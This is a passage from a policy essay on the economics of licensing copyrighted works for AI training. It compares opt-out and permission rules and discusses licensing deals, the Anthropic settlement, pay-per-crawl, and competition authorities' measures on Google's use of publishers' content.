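| Opt-out costing €12 | 1,000,000 | €2 million | −€1 million | €1 million |
| Statutory licence at €1, before running costs | 1,000,000 | €1 million | €0 | €1 million |

The cheap opt-out produces the largest total, but owners as a group are slightly worse off than with no training at all. With the collective licence, the developer uses the same works and the owners get paid. This is close to what Coase predicted, since bargaining is now cheap and the default mostly decides who pays.

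The same licence would be hard to sell under the opt-out rule, because the developer may already use those 900,000 works for free. An owner who doesn't mind training could still object just to get paid. Since the objection costs €1 and the organisation costs 50 cents, objecting is worthwhile only if the price is above €1.50.

Even an opt-out that nobody can afford gives a better total outcome than a permission rule without a collective licence. But this depends on how many owners are reluctant. If more than a fifth of them valued exclusion at €10, using no works would give a better total outcome than using all of them. The right default may therefore differ between kinds of work, and an opt-out rule may suit product descriptions much better than illustrations. Nearly all the artists in Liu and colleagues' survey wanted to keep AI crawlers out, but few of the websites in Lawenda's count refuse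 training.

The example also assumes that a work is worth €2 regardless of which other works the developer has. In practice, one more novel adds almost nothing to a dataset of millions, although novels as a whole add a lot. A novelist who threatens to withdraw her book therefore has little bargaining power even under a permission rule, while an organisation that can withdraw a million books has much more.

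### Who gets a deal

Most of the announced licensing deals went to owners of very large collections. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Both sellers have huge archives, publish news every day and can afford to sue.

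These sums are a poor guide to the price of permission to train, because the deals often also cover fresh articles and the right to show extracts in a chatbot's answers. Publishers also hoped the deals would bring visitors to their sites. Montoya (2026), in *News orgs steer AI development away from Big Tech's capture*, writes that the extra traffic they initially gained from individual AI deals has already eroded. A publisher that accepted links as part of its payment can do little about this, because the developer decides how prominently its chatbot displays them.

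Licensing money goes to whoever controls the material, who may not have created it. Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to posts that users had written without pay. The same year, the academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its books and journals, and some of its authors first heard about it in the news. Academic authors often sign over their copyright, so their publisher doesn't need their permission to license the work.

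A permission rule gives publishers more bargaining power with OpenAI, but it doesn't help authors bargain with their publishers. Authors can do better when they keep some control. HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year AI training licence, half of the $5,000 fee, and included only the books of those who agreed. Staff journalists rarely own their articles, so they depend on their employer or union. The French newspaper Le Monde said it would share a quarter of its AI licensing revenue with its journalists.

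### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion paid for

Anthropic settled authors' claims over pirated copies for about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The payment was not a price for training on the books, because Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and did not get a licence for future training.

The amount makes more sense as the price of avoiding a trial. If it had lost, Anthropic would have owed between about $360 million, at the statutory minimum of $750 a book, and about $72 billion, at the maximum for wilful infringement. Only books registered in time by their owners qualified, so writers received nothing for many other pirated books.

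The lawful alternative is to buy a second-hand copy for perhaps $10 and scan it. A novelist who asks for $3,000 therefore has to offer something the scanned copy doesn't, such as a clean digital file or legal protection in case another judge disagrees with Alsup.

Because the case was a class action, the settlement bound eligible authors and publishers unless they opted out, but they had to file a claim to be paid. For most general-interest books, the author and publisher split the money equally unless they had agreed otherwise.

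### Charging crawlers by the page

A website can also try to sell access automatically. Cloudflare began testing a system called "pay per crawl" in July 2025. When an AI crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price and the rarely used status code 402, "Payment Required". The crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site.

This could cut the €5 cost of reaching an owner to almost nothing, so even a €2 page could sell. But a developer has no reason to pay for a page it can get from Common Crawl's archive, and a crawler that identifies itself as an ordinary browser may never be shown the price. As with RSL, a site could also charge for pictures that belong to someone else.

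Pay per crawl works best against crawlers a site can do without. Few sites can do without Googlebot, which fetches pages for both Google's search results and its AI answers.

### Can publishers bargain with Google?

In his *Like Company* opinion, Advocate General Szpunar writes that publishers who can block scraping and sue over recognisable answers are in "a strong bargaining position" towards chatbot providers, who need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel objects that a party's strength depends on what it can do if talks fail, and that Szpunar doesn't consider this for either side.

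Szpunar notes earlier that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, and that blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. He uses this to show that a publisher that leaves its site open has not consented to AI use. Schrepel thinks it also shows why the publisher can't bargain. A newspaper that refuses risks losing most of its readers, while Google can base its answer on another newspaper's article. Since 2020, five competition authorities, including those of France, Germany and Britain, have examined bargaining between press publishers and Google. According to Schrepel, none found that publishers could bargain, and Szpunar cites none of them.

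This criticism is convincing about Google but less so about other developers. A newspaper can block OpenAI's crawlers and stay in Google's results, although Zhao and Berman's study suggests that it still loses some visits by doing so. A newspaper with an exclusive story is also in a better bargaining position than one reporting football scores that are available elsewhere.

Since 2023, a robots.txt setting called Google-Extended has let publishers refuse to have their pages used to train Google's Gemini while staying in Google's search results. Jing (2026), in *Google Isn’t Competing in AI on a Level Field*, argues that the setting did not separate the two in practice, because Google's search division could still use pages whose publishers had refused, as a Google DeepMind executive testified. Jing calls Google a monopsonist, or dominant buyer, of access to publishers' pages, and argues that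 this dominance also harms rival AI developers, who must compete for material that Google gets through search.

### What competition authorities have done

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in separating search from AI. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, a decision of 3 June 2026, requires Google to let publishers withhold pages from its AI answers and from AI training. Google may not rank a site lower in its ordinary search results for refusing. Publishers must be able to refuse page by page. This should help them bargain, because a newspaper could withhold its investigations and leave its routine news available. The decision gave Google nine months to make all the changes.

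The CMA did not require separate controls for training and live answers outside search, because it saw no evidence that its concerns called for them. Google had objected to separate controls, saying publishers could "free-ride" by staying in the answers to keep their traffic while withholding the training data that makes AI products possible. Some publishers probably would do this, but a novelist may sell the film rights to a book and refuse a translation, and that is not usually called free-riding.

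The British rule is still an opt-out. Some publishers asked the CMA to make Google get their consent first, but the CMA treated that as a matter for the government's copyright policy. Google doesn't have to remove pages that are already in its models, and it may still take withheld pages from open datasets. The CMA also declined to make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, because it thought better controls would cost less.

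Publishers told the CMA that they may feel unable to opt out of Google's AI answers because these are now so prominent in its search results. The CMA still expects its rule to reduce the imbalance, and says it will consider further measures if publishers can't get fair value.

Google announced a worldwide opt-out from its AI search features on the day of the British decision. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*, reported at the end of August that the opt-out was rolling out to all sites. Over the summer, the European Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, both options are unattractive. If publishers stay in, Google's summary may satisfy readers who would otherwise click, and if they leave, they may disappear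 from the part of the page that people see first.

Some publishers want better evidence before they decide whether to opt out. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google had to give British publishers data on clicks from its AI features by 3 December. That data should show a newspaper how many readers the AI answers send it, but the newspaper would have to opt out to learn how many readers would come if it did.

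Google is also offering some publishers money. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) describes a pilot programme in which publishers must give Google broad rights over their content to receive fees for AI-written overviews of their articles. Tobitt's *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (2026) reports that publishers who sign Google's new deals can't opt out of its AI indexing. Google's offer to pay publishers who give up the right to opt out suggests that the right is worth something to the company, though a publisher short of money may sell it cheaply.

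The Turkish Competition Board (2026) also intervened in the terms of these deals, announcing an investigation and interim measures against Google on 2 November. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google must let news publishers refuse AI use without losing visibility elsewhere on Google, treat them equally, and offer terms that reflect the economic value of their content. The announcement set no deadline and gave no method for measuring that value, so the last requirement may be hard to enforce.

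French publishers are asking for something similar. In August, a press association asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for its AI answers, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five French publishers' groups then sent evidence to the Commission's own investigation of Google, which could end in a fine of up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026).

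American publishers have had less success. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed three antitrust suits over Google's unpaid use of publishers' content (Singh, 2026, *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*). Two newspaper publishers lost in March, and the education company Chegg and the magazine owner Penske Media lost in September. Singh argues that the judge rejected only these companies' legal theories, and that a government case about Google's power as a buyer could avoid many of the same problems.

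Even if opting out had no effect on search rankings, publishers would face a collective action problem. If one newspaper leaves Google's AI answers, Google can summarise its competitors' articles instead. If they all left, Google would have little news to summarise and a good reason to pay. But each newspaper would rather wait for the others to leave, and competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on a boycott. A regulator or a collective licensing organisation may therefore help small publishers more than a better opt-out button would.

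### The developers' economic case

In a Meta-funded study for the Lisbon Council think tank, Biga argues that an opt-out rule is the best compromise between access and control. He estimates that the EU's economy could gain €942 billion by 2035 under an opt-out rule, compared with an opt-in rule that substantially slows AI development. With no restrictions on mining, the gain would be €1.2 trillion. Biga calls the €258 billion difference the price of letting creators object.

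The reasoning behind the numbers is similar to the €2 example: an opt-in rule makes developers deal with too many owners who can each say no, which economists call the "tragedy of the anticommons". Biga adds that changing the rules now would penalise European companies that relied on the existing ones when they invested, and that creators could still sue over a model's output. The study also warns that countries with strict rules will not be able to build models that understand their own languages and cultures.

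The transaction-cost argument is sound for small owners, but the €942 billion figure deserves much less weight. It is based on the assumption that an opt-in rule would substantially slow AI down, which the two sides dispute. Biga also says that AI companies can easily move to countries with looser rules. If so, European businesses could keep using models trained there, and most of the gains from using AI would remain. The €258 billion figure is also hard to reconcile with the small losses that Fan and colleagues measured.

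A second study, Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM equation* (2026), says €600 billion of Europe's AI opportunity depends on text and data mining. Google and the trade association CCIA Europe commissioned it. Even if AI needs mining, that doesn't show the mining must be unpaid, since developers can also mine work under paid licences.

Biga would rather let AI products become profitable before requiring their developers to pay, because early fees could put out of business the companies that creators hope to earn from. That worry is reasonable for start-ups, but it is a weak reason to exempt Google or Meta. A royalty based on revenue, like the one India has proposed, would largely address the worry about start-ups.

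ITIF, an American technology think tank, also opposes broad mandatory licensing for training in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026). It prefers targeted measures against harmful outputs and poor transparency. These would help a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot repeats, but would do little for one who loses work to AI songs that don't copy any specific work.

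### Does an opt-out lower the price?

The Digital Creators Coalition argues that owners can get a fair price only if they can refuse an offer. It says a right to payment alone would completely undermine their ability to negotiate. An opt-out rule lets owners refuse, but creators can argue that it lowers prices for everyone, including those who object. A developer that can use most owners' work for free has less need to buy the rest.

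How far this is true depends on how easily one work can replace another. A developer with 900,000 free holiday photographs has little reason to pay for one more, so a photographer who opts out will probably keep her pictures out of training without earning anything from them. Medical publishers are in a stronger position, because Fan and colleagues' results suggest that free text does not fully replace their pages.

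The Digital Creators Coalition also says there is no market failure that would justify a statutory licence. That is plausible for News Corp, which can negotiate with OpenAI directly, but much less so for the owner of a work worth €2 that costs €5 to license. Under a strict permission rule she could charge for her work in theory, but no one will offer to pay unless a collective organisation can license it cheaply.

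A good test would compare what developers pay for similar works in countries with different defaults, but most contracts are secret, and one contract may cover training in several countries.
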